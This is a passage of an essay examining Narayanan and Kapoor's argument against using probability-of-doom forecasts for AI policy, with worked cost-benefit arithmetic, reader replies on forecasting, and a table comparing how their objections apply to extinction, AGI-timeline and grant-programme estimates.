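Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high probability of doom can signal membership in the AI safety community. They add that a very unsure forecaster does best under the logarithmic score by choosing a figure towards the top of her range, because of the penalty for going too low. But if she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, her best report is the average, 0.505%, which is also the figure she should use in a decision.

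Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the results since 2024, in which forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. Citing earlier research, they also preferred the superforecasters' estimates to the experts', but the two groups turned out equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were further off on AI. None of this shows that the risk is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor think, because someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still overestimate how dangerous it is.

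### What a government would do instead

The essay's political argument applies whether the estimates are too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, the people who lose by it are entitled to an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't an adequate one. They also worry about how officials use such numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the label fits only people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower.

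They want governments to adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, an approach similar to robust decision making. They also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence, and forecasters to explain their process and evidence. They see a use for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They reject restrictions on AI development, saying these would probably increase existential risk, a claim they promised to argue for later.

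A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The same reader asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

A small calculation shows what the second question involves. Suppose a restriction on AI costs $10,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. At the usual $10 million for a life, it is worth

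0.1 × p × $10 million = $1 million × p

to each person, where p is the risk without it. It pays if p is above 1%. At the experts' median of 3% it is worth $30,000, and at the superforecasters' 0.38% it is worth $3,800. A rule that companies must report accidents might cost $20 per person and save $30 in ordinary accidents, so it pays even at zero. A government that adopts only policies of the second kind will reject the restriction, and so do what it would have done if it were sure that p was below 1%.

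A government that rejects a restriction because the risk is too small has estimated that risk, even if it states no number, and nobody can ask where an unstated estimate came from. This doesn't apply if the government has another reason, such as that the restriction wouldn't work or that it has no right to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a political view, and someone who thinks the risk is 10% will reply that companies are imposing that risk on her without her consent.

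A product manager at Metaculus, who used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to the essay that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer. She also argued that numbers let people say what would change their minds. In her example, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. When the attack happens, the first raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand and the second raises theirs to 10.2%.

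The example is more useful than she intended, because the first person's numbers can't all be right. If she gives the attack a 1% chance and would then believe one in a thousand, she must already believe at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times her stated figure. The reply calls her change of mind tenfold, and with one in 100,000 after the attack the numbers would fit. A reader can find the mistake only because the figures are there.

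She also described how the Metaculus crowd forecast whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Its probability was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Newspapers disagreed about what would happen, but troops were gathering at the border throughout those weeks, and the question was settled within three months. The example therefore supports forecasting AI milestones more than it supports forecasting extinction.

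Another reader of the essay raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone were sure that a rocket would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but building the rocket would still be essential. A probability of doom from AI likewise includes guesses about what people will do to prevent it, and companies work on controlling their systems anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. A government needs to know how a policy would change the risk, and a single probability of doom doesn't show that.

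### Which objections reach other estimates

Most strategy advice is about smaller things than extinction. Here is how the objections apply to three kinds of claim:

| Objection | AI causes extinction by 2100 | AGI arrives by a given year | The adviser's claim about her programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No similar past cases | Yes | Partly: there are trends, but no earlier AGI | Mostly no: she has 40 earlier grants |
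| No tested theory | Yes | Partly: one assumption can move a model's date by 20 years | Hardly matters, because she relies on the grants |
| Nobody can measure the forecaster's skill | Yes | For distant years only | Only for the comparison with keeping the money |
| Believers make the estimates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The public is owed a justification | If a government restricts people | If a government restricts people | Not while a private foundation pays |

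Timelines fall in the middle, partly because a milestone that anyone can check tends to be narrower than the one a planner cares about, so a good record on the first is only partial evidence about the second. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an example from 2024, when more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters put the probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought the definition too weak to mean much for policy. They suggest measuring how people's work changes when they use AI, which is more expensive than an exam but closer to what planners care about.

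The objection about believers applies in every column, and it may be most serious for ordinary recommendations. The XPT included people who thought the danger was small, but an adviser who has spent a year designing a programme, and might end up running it, usually makes her estimate alone. The foundation could ask somebody with no stake in the programme to fill in the same table of indicators before seeing hers.

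Whether a number needs a public justification depends on what someone does with it. The foundation can spend its own $10 million on a 56% chance if its board is satisfied. If the adviser used the same entry to ask a ministry for tax money, she would have to justify the 40 grants to taxpayers who had never agreed to the bet. If she asked the ministry to ban something, she would also have to justify the ban to the people who had to stop doing it.
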